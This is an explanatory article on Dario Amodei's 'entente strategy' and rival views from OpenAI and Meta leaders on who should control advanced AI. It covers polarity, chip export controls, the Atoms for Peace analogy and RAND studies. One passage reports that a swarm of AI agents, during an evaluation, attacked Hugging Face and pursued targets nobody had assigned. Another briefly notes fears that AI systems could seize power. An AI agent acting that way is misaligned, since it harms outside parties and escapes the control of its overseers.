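# The entente strategy and rival views of who should hold advanced AI, in the public visions of AI companies

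## What polarity means, and which company essays are at issue

Since 2023 the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have published essays on how it will change the world, and several have written about who should hold it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in advanced AI and use that lead to set terms for everyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, have instead stressed that AI should reach as many people as possible.

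Amodei calls his proposal an "entente strategy". An entente is an understanding between states that stops short of a full alliance. The physicist Max Tegmark attributes the term both to Amodei and to the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. The proposal is hard to compare with Altman's or Zuckerberg's without first defining some terms, because a "lead" is something states have over other states, while what is spread may be medicines, software or power.

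### Polarity and the singleton

Polarity is the number of independent centres of decisive power in a world. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it to count great powers. The Cold War is the usual example of a bipolar world, which has two centres. The decade after the Soviet collapse is the usual example of a unipolar world, which has one. A multipolar world has several.

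*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), borrows the mathematical term for a set with one member to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton is therefore an extreme case of unipolarity. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, but it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, so the world was unipolar but not a singleton.

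A singleton need not be a tyranny, or even a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, and a moral code that enforces itself on everyone. People inside a singleton might pursue very different goals, as the citizens of a liberal state do.

His argument for a good singleton is that many independent powers may fail to coordinate to stop an arms race that none of them wants, or to prevent one state or small group from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it against the rest. His main argument against a singleton is that its errors would be very hard to correct. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better examples abroad can inspire reform, but none of these protections exist under a bad singleton.

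Bostrom says that, in his opinion, life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton. He names a breakthrough in AI as one route, since a leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. He supports the prediction partly with a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies, but that trend is weak evidence for predicting a form of order that has never existed.

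Arena Magazine read Amodei's 2024 essay as offering the possibility of long-term hegemony for Western democracies. That would make the world unipolar if the coalition he proposes counts as a single centre of power. The coalition would be a singleton only if its member governments decided as one and could suppress every challenger.

### Four ways to count

One can count centres of power among states, companies, individuals or AI systems, and the counts can differ. Suppose one country holds all the most capable models, three rival companies there build them, 500 million people around the world use them, and each company runs a million copies of its model. This world is unipolar among states, but multipolar among companies, at least while the government leaves the three alone. Among individuals, it depends on what counts as power, because 500 million people can use the models but perhaps a few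 dozen executives and officials can decide how the models behave. Among AI systems, there could be three centres of power if the copies of each model act together on goals of their own, and there are none if the models only carry out instructions.

The last case has become less fanciful. In July 2026, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction) attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" that went after targets nobody had asked it to attack. The economic damage was small, and such a swarm falls far short of decisive power. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same disposition.

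Company leaders move between these levels, and the shifts are easy to miss. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Altman named two ways AI progress could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in one person or company. Neither concerns which country leads. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) recounts that in November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, split the question into commercial, national and human planes. On the commercial plane they want many companies to succeed, which leaves open how many countries should have such companies.

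Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, but he told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. In the same exchange, which Garrison Lovely quotes in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he spoke of some joint oversight by several elected governments. Amodei has also rejected rule by AI systems. According to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), he wrote in a post of 25 November that automating a task differs from handing over governance, and that the latter is a bad idea even if machines decide faster and better.

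### Benefits, access and control

"Distribution" is ambiguous too. A country that imports medicines foreign researchers designed with AI shares in the benefits, because its people live longer. But it has no say over which diseases the researchers study, and its hospitals depend on the seller.

A country that rents an AI model over the internet has access to it. Its scientists can use the model to study a local crop disease, and its civil servants can use it to work on the tax code. But the company that runs the model still sets the price, decides which requests to refuse, and can close the account.

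A country that owns both the model and the datacenter has control. It can retrain the model, use it for military planning, or keep it from others, and no foreign company can switch it off. A country has partial control when it downloads a model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces. It can run or alter the model, as anyone can, and no one can take it away. But to run the model at scale it needs advanced chips, which a foreign government may refuse to sell.

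Of these, control bears most directly on polarity. One agency could hold all the control and still share the benefits generously. Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up in advance might divide the gains more fairly than a race in which the winner keeps them. A world of five rival states, each with its own model, could leave most people poor. Two executives can therefore agree that everyone should have the medicines but disagree completely about who should control the datacenters.

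Altman has at times kept the meanings apart. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, he hoped that the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which he meant AI generally smarter than humans), access to it, and its governance would be shared widely and fairly. Two years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he proposed that developers first solve alignment, which he explains as getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". "Cheap" and "widely available" are about access, and the rest of the phrase is about control. Altman does not say how much concentration would be too much.

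Lovely objects in Obsolete that when people in Silicon Valley talk of "democratizing AI", they tend to mean lower prices or, at best, models that reflect their users' values. His example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out Claude's values. It was up to Anthropic whether and how to use the answers. Lovely is right that such consultation does not transfer control, however sincerely the company listens. But access still matters, because a clinic that can afford a good diagnostic model is better off than one that cannot, whoever owns the model.

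### Powerful AI

Control matters so much in this dispute because of the kind of AI the authors expect. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives it these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, video, mouse and keyboard control, and the internet.
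- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces on one.

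His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He does not expect such a country to transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own pace, some data do not exist, clinical trials take years, and physical laws and human institutions impose further limits. He thinks intelligence would get around many of these limits, but only over time.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the link to world power explicit. It repeats the definition and asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state on the day when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world, taking ten mental steps for every one of ours. Amodei worries, among other things, that the geniuses might seize power for themselves, and that a dictator or a rogue company might own them and use them to dominate everyone else. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* uses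 the word "superintelligence" but offers no comparable checklist, so the two men may not always have the same system in mind.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. It matters for polarity because a developer a few months ahead might extend that lead with each round. Altman saw a "larval version" of it in 2025, in researchers who used AI tools to make better AI. By September 2026 Amodei thought that recursive self-improvement itself was starting across the industry. Outside assessments are more guarded. Puel (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that most recent ones cannot rule out a drastic acceleration within one to two years, which is a weaker claim than predicting one.

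### The main texts

The table below lists the public texts in which company leaders have set out their views most fully. Anthropic's begin with the two essays above. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* then turns to binding regulation, and the latest are the September 2026 essay and its sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's are Altman's two essays, his 2024 newspaper article *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, and his post with Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out the post's proposals. For Meta, Zuckerberg wrote *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* and *Personal Superintelligence*, and Alexandr Wang, its head of AI, wrote *Superintelligence is Arriving*, which Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) describes.

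| Month | Author and company | Text | Claim in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | The world should share AGI's benefits, access and governance widely. |
| July 2024 | Altman, OpenAI | *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* | A US-led coalition should shape AI before authoritarian states do. |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg, Meta | *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* | Open models keep power from gathering in a few companies. |
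| October 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI could do immense good, and democracies should lead in it. |
| June 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | *The Gentle Singularity* | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | *Personal Superintelligence* | Each person should have a superintelligence for their own aims. |
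| January 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Democracies must outpace autocracies and still avoid catastrophe. |
| June 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Governments should test frontier models and be able to block unsafe ones. |
| September 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Companies, then democracies, then all states should slow gains in capability. |
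| November 2026 | Wang, Meta | *Superintelligence is Arriving* | AI should widen human autonomy. |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, OpenAI | *People must remain in control of the future* | Superintelligence needs limits relative to people, and no single company should win. |
| November 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Law should limit AI's speed, and authoritarian states must not build it first. |

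Altman's 2024 article complicates the simple contrast between the two companies, because he was arguing for a coalition of democracies three months before Amodei published the entente strategy.

These texts state the aims of interested parties and are poor forecasts. Amodei does not present his essays as forecasts. He calls the contents of his 2024 essay "guesses" and writes that nothing in the January 2026 essay is meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He also admits to a worry about "talking your book", that is, praising what one has to sell. The worry is fair. Quartz read the January essay as partly "a positioning statement", and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq eleven days before Part 2 appeared.

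The aims also don't bind anyone. Some of the texts contain promises or reports of conduct, which outsiders can check. Puel reports that Amodei announced alongside Part 2 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's pause in training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Such passages deserve more weight than a hope about what the world will look like in 2035. Even so, Anthropic made its promise voluntarily and could withdraw it.

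A chief executive's essay is also weak evidence of what the rest of the company thinks. According to Exame, the news site Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees favoured delegating part of society's decision-making to more capable AI. Amodei replied in a post on 25 November.

The authors also change their minds. In 2023 Amodei thought that calls to slow AI made little sense, but by September 2026 he was making one. In 2025 Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available once it was safe. In November 2026 he proposed limits on its intelligence, and said this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

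## Amodei's entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei's 2024 essay is mostly hopeful and mainly concerns medicine, mental health, poverty and work. The section on peace and governance is less hopeful. It covers conflict between states and the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each state. The entente strategy is Amodei's answer to the conflict between states, and he expects its success to help with the struggle within them.

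### Why he thinks democracies must act

Amodei expects powerful AI to improve health almost by its nature, because more intelligence speeds up research. He sees no strong reason to believe that it will also favour democracy and peace, because opposing sides in politics can use the same tools. He worries that it may do the reverse by giving autocrats better propaganda and surveillance.

He supports this with examples of past hopes that failed. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought war was a thing of the past. Thirty years ago, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama announced the "End of History", the final triumph of liberal democracy. American policymakers believed that trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. These cases are good evidence that wealth and new technology do not reliably bring democracy,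 but weak evidence about which side AI will help more, which Amodei does not claim to know. He concludes that people will have to fight for the outcome they want, and that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

Amodei therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. He thinks they must avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and should prevent human rights abuses within those states. A modest lead might be enough to deter an attack, but changing how a foreign government treats its own citizens would take a much larger one, and that government would resist much harder.

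### The stick and the carrot

A coalition of democracies would first secure AI's supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The supply chain is a plausible place to start because few countries control it. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, name the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as the places that dominate AI hardware outside China. Scaling up means building larger datacenters, which can train stronger models and run more copies of them. Restricting rivals' access to advanced chips widens the gap between them and the coalition.

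The coalition would then use its lead both to build "robust military superiority" with AI, which Amodei calls the stick, and to offer a growing group of countries the benefits of powerful AI, which he calls the carrot, if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they too were better off taking the deal. They would stop competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits, and avoid a fight with a stronger enemy.

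Amodei does not say which countries would belong to the coalition at the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered who would join a similar club built around American allies. The core would be the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would probably join because they help make AI hardware. India would be outside, along with Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, because its foreign policy is more transactional and less aligned with American interests. India is the world's most populous democracy, so choosing members for their loyalty would produce a different coalition from choosing them for being democracies.

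The stick, military superiority, is no better specified. A January 2025 reply in Arena Magazine praised the essay but called its geopolitical plan "woefully under-specified". It asked how quickly superintelligence would produce military superiority, since armies must destroy or disable things in the physical world and new weapons must go through Pentagon procurement. It also asked how China would react to an open plan for lasting American hegemony, and whether carrying out the plan might start a war.

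Amodei carefully applies his limits on what intelligence can do quickly to biology, but he doesn't apply them to weapons. A coalition could be a year ahead in AI models and still have much the same ships, missiles and factories as before. The military advantage expected from that lead might come much later, giving the rival time to catch up.

The general idea has since gained supporters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Anthropic has also returned to the theme, most vividly in a post that sets out two scenarios for 2028. The strategy has determined opponents too, including Tegmark, who calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

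### "Eternal 1991" and the second front

If the plan works, Amodei thinks it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand and Fukuyama's hopes come true. The name refers to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. America's advantage afterward faded, as Amodei notes in his list of disappointments, so a lasting advantage would need something that was missing then.

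Amodei suggests that democracies "may be able to parlay" AI superiority into a durable advantage, but he does not describe how. One possibility is recursive self-improvement, but in a footnote he expects its effect to be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The lasting lead that his "eternal 1991" depends on therefore remains a hope.

Amodei calls the entente strategy his "current guess" at the best way to proceed, and says the advantage he wants may be "even just a temporary one". He expects the strategy to be very difficult and to need close cooperation between AI companies and governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick. Critics sometimes treat the passage as a blueprint, which is unfair given these hedges. Still, the hedge about a temporary advantage is awkward, because a rival that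 expects the coalition's lead to fade has a good reason to wait.

Amodei is more hopeful about the struggle inside countries, provided that democracies control the most powerful AI. In that case, he thinks, AI may come to favour democracy everywhere. Democratic governments could counter propaganda from autocracies and offer information channels and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor. He adds that they probably would not need propaganda of their own.

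He gives two reasons why this might move governments towards democracy. First, health, education and well-being should all improve, and he says all three are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders. China, which he has just cited as a country that grew richer without becoming freer, is an obvious counterexample, and he claims only that the link has held to some extent. Second, repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from learning that others share their discontent. Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia, has written about ways to overcome this. Amodei imagines everyone having access to an AI with a superhuman version of Popović's skills, which dictators could neither block nor censor.

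He also hopes that AI will improve democracies themselves by making courts more impartial, helping citizens find common ground, and making it easier for people to claim the public services they are entitled to. He admits that these ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

The two fronts conflict. The coalition asks an autocrat to stop competing and accept the benefits of AI, but if he agrees, his citizens may receive a tool designed to weaken his control over them. The deal could therefore ruin him even if it would be excellent for his country. Rulers would be more likely to accept if the coalition promised to leave their regimes alone, but that would mean giving up one of Amodei's reasons for wanting the coalition to lead.

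### The Atoms for Peace comparison

Amodei calls the carrot "a bit analogous" to "Atoms for Peace", the programme President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Until then the United States had tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret, even from close allies, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949. Eisenhower offered other countries help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In exchange, Zelikow and colleagues explain, the recipients agreed to forgo military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, provided the help and the monitoring. The Soviet Union ran a parallel programme.

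Experts doubted the plan from the start. According to *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's chief nuclear official, did not believe that the great powers would ever contribute enough nuclear material to matter. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer thought the plan's link to disarmament was sentimental. The United States and the Soviet Union never made the joint contributions, and both kept building weapons in enormous numbers.

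The Arms Control Association says that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American civilian nuclear assistance to military uses. The best-known case is CIRUS, a research reactor in India. Canada supplied the reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. The National Security Archive describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal, which gave India wide scope to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. By 1968 Canadian officials had learned, to their alarm, that India might be working on a nuclear device. India maintained that its promise of peaceful use allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. American officials thought such explosions amounted to a weapons capability, but India tested a device in 1974.

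*The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* adds France, Britain and Russia to the list of countries that used civilian plants to make bombs. This overstates the case against Eisenhower's programme, which he proposed in 1953. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain in 1952.

The programme also had lasting benefits. The Arms Control Association credits it with the IAEA, the concept of nuclear safeguards and, most importantly, the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons. The association judges Eisenhower no more or less successful than his successors at combining America's nuclear arsenal with efforts to keep others from getting one. But the IAEA began work four years after the speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, whereas Amodei's essay is about the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

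The comparison with Atoms for Peace fits some parts of the entente strategy better than others. Atoms for Peace was a deal with third countries and did not ask the Soviet Union, the main rival, to stop competing, whereas Amodei's bargain is meant to end with that request. His plan also withholds chips from adversaries while sharing benefits with friends, combining two policies that the United States had tried one after the other.

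The United States also could not control the whole supply of nuclear help. Sarkar found in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that France and India had negotiated a reactor agreement in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech, partly because both resented American secrecy. The AI coalition would face a similar problem wherever another supplier offered something nearly as good with fewer conditions.

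CIRUS also shows why it matters what the coalition would share. The reactor stayed in India and ran until 2010. The owner of a model can end rented access to it, which protects the coalition from another CIRUS but makes the offer less attractive. Finished medicines avoid both problems, because they are hard to turn into weapons or take back. Amodei speaks only of "the benefits of powerful AI" and does not say whether these would be medicines, access to models, or the models themselves.

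Zelikow and colleagues sketch an AI version of Eisenhower's offer, in which the leading AI producers would share benefits with countries that accept safeguards on their own AI work, perhaps with export controls to enforce the deal. They think the idea is worth considering but take no position on it. They warn that it is premature and unwise to copy atomic arrangements that formally divide the world into "haves" and "have nots".

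### When a rival would accept: an illustration

The following example uses invented numbers to show the logic of the bargain.

Suppose a rival state must choose between joining the coalition's order and holding out. If it joins, it gains 40 if the coalition keeps its promise to share benefits, and nothing if the coalition breaks it. If the chance that the coalition keeps its promise is q, joining is worth 40 × q.

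If the rival holds out, it may catch up in AI, which is worth 100 to it, or fail and end up weak and isolated, which is worth −20. If p is the chance of catching up, holding out is worth 100 × p − 20 × (1 − p). The rival joins when joining is worth more than that.

| Chance of catching up (p) | Value of holding out | Chance of a kept promise (q) needed for joining to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | None is enough, since a certain promise only ties |
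| 0.4 | 28 | Above 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 16 | Above 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −8 | Any |

If the rival's chance of catching up, p, is 0.5, no promise will persuade it to join the coalition. At p = 0.4, it will join only if it is quite confident that the coalition will keep its promise. At p = 0.1, it loses by holding out, so on these figures it would join even if it thought the promise worthless.

That last result is too favourable to the coalition, because it assumes that a broken promise leaves the rival no worse off. A state that gave up its own AI programme and then found the benefits withheld would be weak and isolated too. If this is also a loss of 20, joining is worth 40 × q − 20 × (1 − q), and the rival joins only when q is more than twice p. At p = 0.4 it needs q above 0.8, and even at p = 0.1 it needs q above 0.2. The bargain depends on both a large lead and a trusted promise, and neither can fully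 replace the other.

A large lead can also make the coalition's promise harder to believe. The coalition has a selfish reason to keep its word while it needs the rival's cooperation. That reason weakens once the coalition is far ahead, and the rival can foresee this when deciding whether to cooperate. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the stronger side cannot easily guarantee how it will act later. The coalition would have to visibly limit its ability to break the promise, for instance by delivering benefits early or by giving members a say in how it distributes them. Amodei asks for wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick, but he does not discuss how a superior power could make its offer credible.

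Events of the past two years give cautious governments some grounds for doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, asked whether export controls could build a global AI ecosystem under American leadership. The Trump administration rescinded the framework within months. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, later reported growing interest among American allies in computing power from elsewhere. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, sees European wariness of depending on the United States as a legitimate response to an imbalance that has built up over time. Some of these allies would be founding members of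 any entente, and if they doubt the promise, an adversary would presumably doubt it more.

The illustration leaves out one of the worst possibilities. A rival that sees its chance of catching up shrinking each year might sabotage datacenters, or attack while it still has a chance of success, rather than join or wait.

### Two tensions in the essay

The entente's offer to share AI's benefits is conditional, but Amodei elsewhere writes about help for poor countries as a duty. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He hopes that perhaps half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual economic growth in the developing world.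 He does not make any of these hopes conditional on how a country is governed or whose side it takes.

A poor country's government might stay neutral, or be a dictatorship that refuses the coalition's terms. Withholding a malaria vaccine would punish children for their government's choice, but sending it anyway would leave the coalition with less to bargain with. The coalition could resolve this conflict by giving medicines to everyone and reserving computing power or the strongest models for its members. Amodei does not make this division, though it is a sensible one.

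Sharing benefits unconditionally would also weaken the incentive to join the coalition. Take the simpler form of the illustration, where a rival loses nothing if the coalition breaks its promise, and suppose the coalition gives half of the 40 to everyone and keeps the other half for members. A rival with p = 0.3 previously needed q above 0.4 before it would join. It now needs q above 0.8, because it already has part of what membership offered. A rival whose chance of catching up is one in three or better would never prefer to join. Generosity may still be right, but a coalition that depended on the bargain would feel pressure to be less generous.

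The essay's closing pages also fit poorly with the strategy. Amodei recalls *The Player of Games*, a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a man from the Culture, a free and cooperative civilisation, beats the emperor of a militaristic state at the game that state uses to choose its leaders. Amodei takes this to mean that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. He thinks that intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to bring people together, and that humanity was already moving towards democracy and the rule of law, at least as a statistical tendency. But if liberal values win because they attract people, it is unclear why they should need robust military superiority and a blockade on chips.

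The best defence of combining force and attraction is that they work in sequence. Force keeps democracies from being conquered, and once they are safe, attraction spreads democracy further. This matches Amodei's claim that AI may favour democracy everywhere if democracies control the strongest systems. *The Player of Games* also supports it, though not in the way he uses the novel. The Culture is by far the stronger civilisation, and its agents send the player to bring the empire down, so its values never compete on equal terms. The sequence is harder to reconcile with his view, earlier in the essay, that the triumph of liberal democracy may not even be likely. If the trend towards freedom is that uncertain, the strategy has to depend mostly on military superiority, and the closing pages describe a hope about what would follow victory.

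### The RAND paper

Amodei writes in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the same plan. RAND appears never to have published a paper under that title. The closest work in print is the essay by Zelikow and colleagues, which the Hoover Institution published two months after Amodei's. Its authors include Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

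They call on the United States and its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI, and propose widening circles of cooperation. A small group, built on the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, would study the gravest threats and prepare defences. A larger group would bring together the suppliers of computing power. Beyond that, the project would help make the benefits of AI broadly available.

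Zelikow and colleagues' plan resembles Amodei's, but its aims differ. They want to protect democracies from surprise by hostile states, and they set aside how armed forces should use AI. They take no position on whether AGI is near. They would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it set up an AI safety institute, since everyone faces some of the same dangers. They do not suggest that adversaries should eventually give up competing.

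RAND has since published a good deal on the race for advanced AI, much of it far from Amodei's view. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI through the economy. If so, a coalition could reach powerful AI first and still lose to a rival that used weaker models better. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however its development unfolds, and they say explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the race. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) call for a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competing actors for humans and AI to coexist.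 Amodei's end state has far less competition, because the holdouts have stopped competing with the coalition.

RAND researchers have also modelled why states race to develop AI. In their model, each state weighs the benefits of moving first against risks such as losing control of an AI system. They find that incentives favour acceleration until states have ways to coordinate, which must rest on a shared understanding of the global risks. They concede that the model misses much of the complexity of the present race.

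RAND's *Infinite Potential* uses "entente" in a sense close to the opposite of Amodei's. In the exercise behind it, participants had to recommend how the United States should respond after the arrival of AGI. Those who worried most about falling behind China tended to favour countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to sacrifice absolute advantage over China to reach an entente with it. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first to AGI gives a durable advantage, because their view on that affected how much instability with China they would risk.

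## How Anthropic restated the democratic lead in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost far less to train. Shares in Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, fell by about 17%. Some observers saw R1 as a reason to lift America's limits on chip sales to China. Amodei, who had called for stricter limits a few weeks earlier, replied by recasting the entente strategy as a choice between two worlds.

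### Unipolar or bipolar

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argues that when training gets cheaper, AI companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model, because smarter models are worth so much. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. An engineering trick that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40% for $5 million, but the company would instead spend $10 million or more on a model that solves more than 40%. Amodei says American companies will adopt DeepSeek's tricks too, so the number of chips each country can get still matters most.

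Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, and if China got them too, the world would be bipolar. Otherwise it would be unipolar, at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have such models. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep millions of chips out of China. He didn't think DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had failed, because they weren't designed to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

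Amodei now says recursive self-improvement, which he had played down three months earlier, could make a temporary lead durable. He still calls this only a possibility, and says it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last.

Amodei also argues that a bipolar world might not stay balanced, because even with equal AI, China could probably put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and it has a large industrial base. He offers little evidence for this forecast. It also creates a problem for his own plan, because if factories matter so much that China would win with equal AI, a small American lead might not be enough either.

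The technology news site 404 Media, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, conceded that it would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but objected that these are not the only choices. This is a fair criticism of the essay, which treats the number of chips in China as decisive. Soon afterwards, Amodei described a less stark future in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. He wanted a two-year American lead, the largest he thought feasible, partly to leave time for safety work. In the long run, he said, the world would need some kind of international governance of AI, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. He doubted that a plan to crush America's adversaries would even work.

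Amodei also changed the terms of the carrot in the interview. In a footnote to the January essay, he had written that the aim was to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should be able to enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. He told ChinaTalk that a company could do both by keeping the model on its own computers and renting time on it to Chinese users who were developing cancer drugs or better sources of energy, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines.

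Renting access in this way would put helping ordinary people ahead of the coalition's bargaining power, a choice that the 2024 essay had left open. The filter would have to catch more than weapons questions, because a Chinese developer could ask a rented model thousands of harmless questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. In the same interview, Amodei described distillation as a security problem that would never quite go away. By 2026 it was one of Anthropic's main complaints about Chinese companies.

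In February 2025 governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Anthropic called it a missed opportunity and named three topics for the next one, starting with the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI, followed by security risks and economic disruption. The company asked governments to pay more attention to the AI supply chain and to use AI judiciously in defence of free societies. It was now calling for a democratic lead without making an offer to countries outside the democratic camp, though the statement is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission proves little.

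### Ranking the threats

Amodei returned to the subject at length in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a 38-page sequel to the 2024 essay. He argues that powerful AI could make tyranny much worse by removing a limit on dictators, who have always needed people to carry out their orders and have sometimes been refused. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. A surveillance system could read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI that had known someone for years could gradually reshape that person's opinions. He adds that a "virtual Bismarck", named after the chancellor who united Germany, could give a ruler strategic advice and help combine the other tools.

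He then ranks who might use such tools to seize power, going by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. From most to least worrying, they are:

1. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP). China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They need these tools to defend themselves, but so few people can operate them that a government could slip past the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its forces on its own citizens.
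3. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters. They can't build the strongest models, but they could seize the datacenters on their soil and run those models for their own ends.
4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and contact with millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

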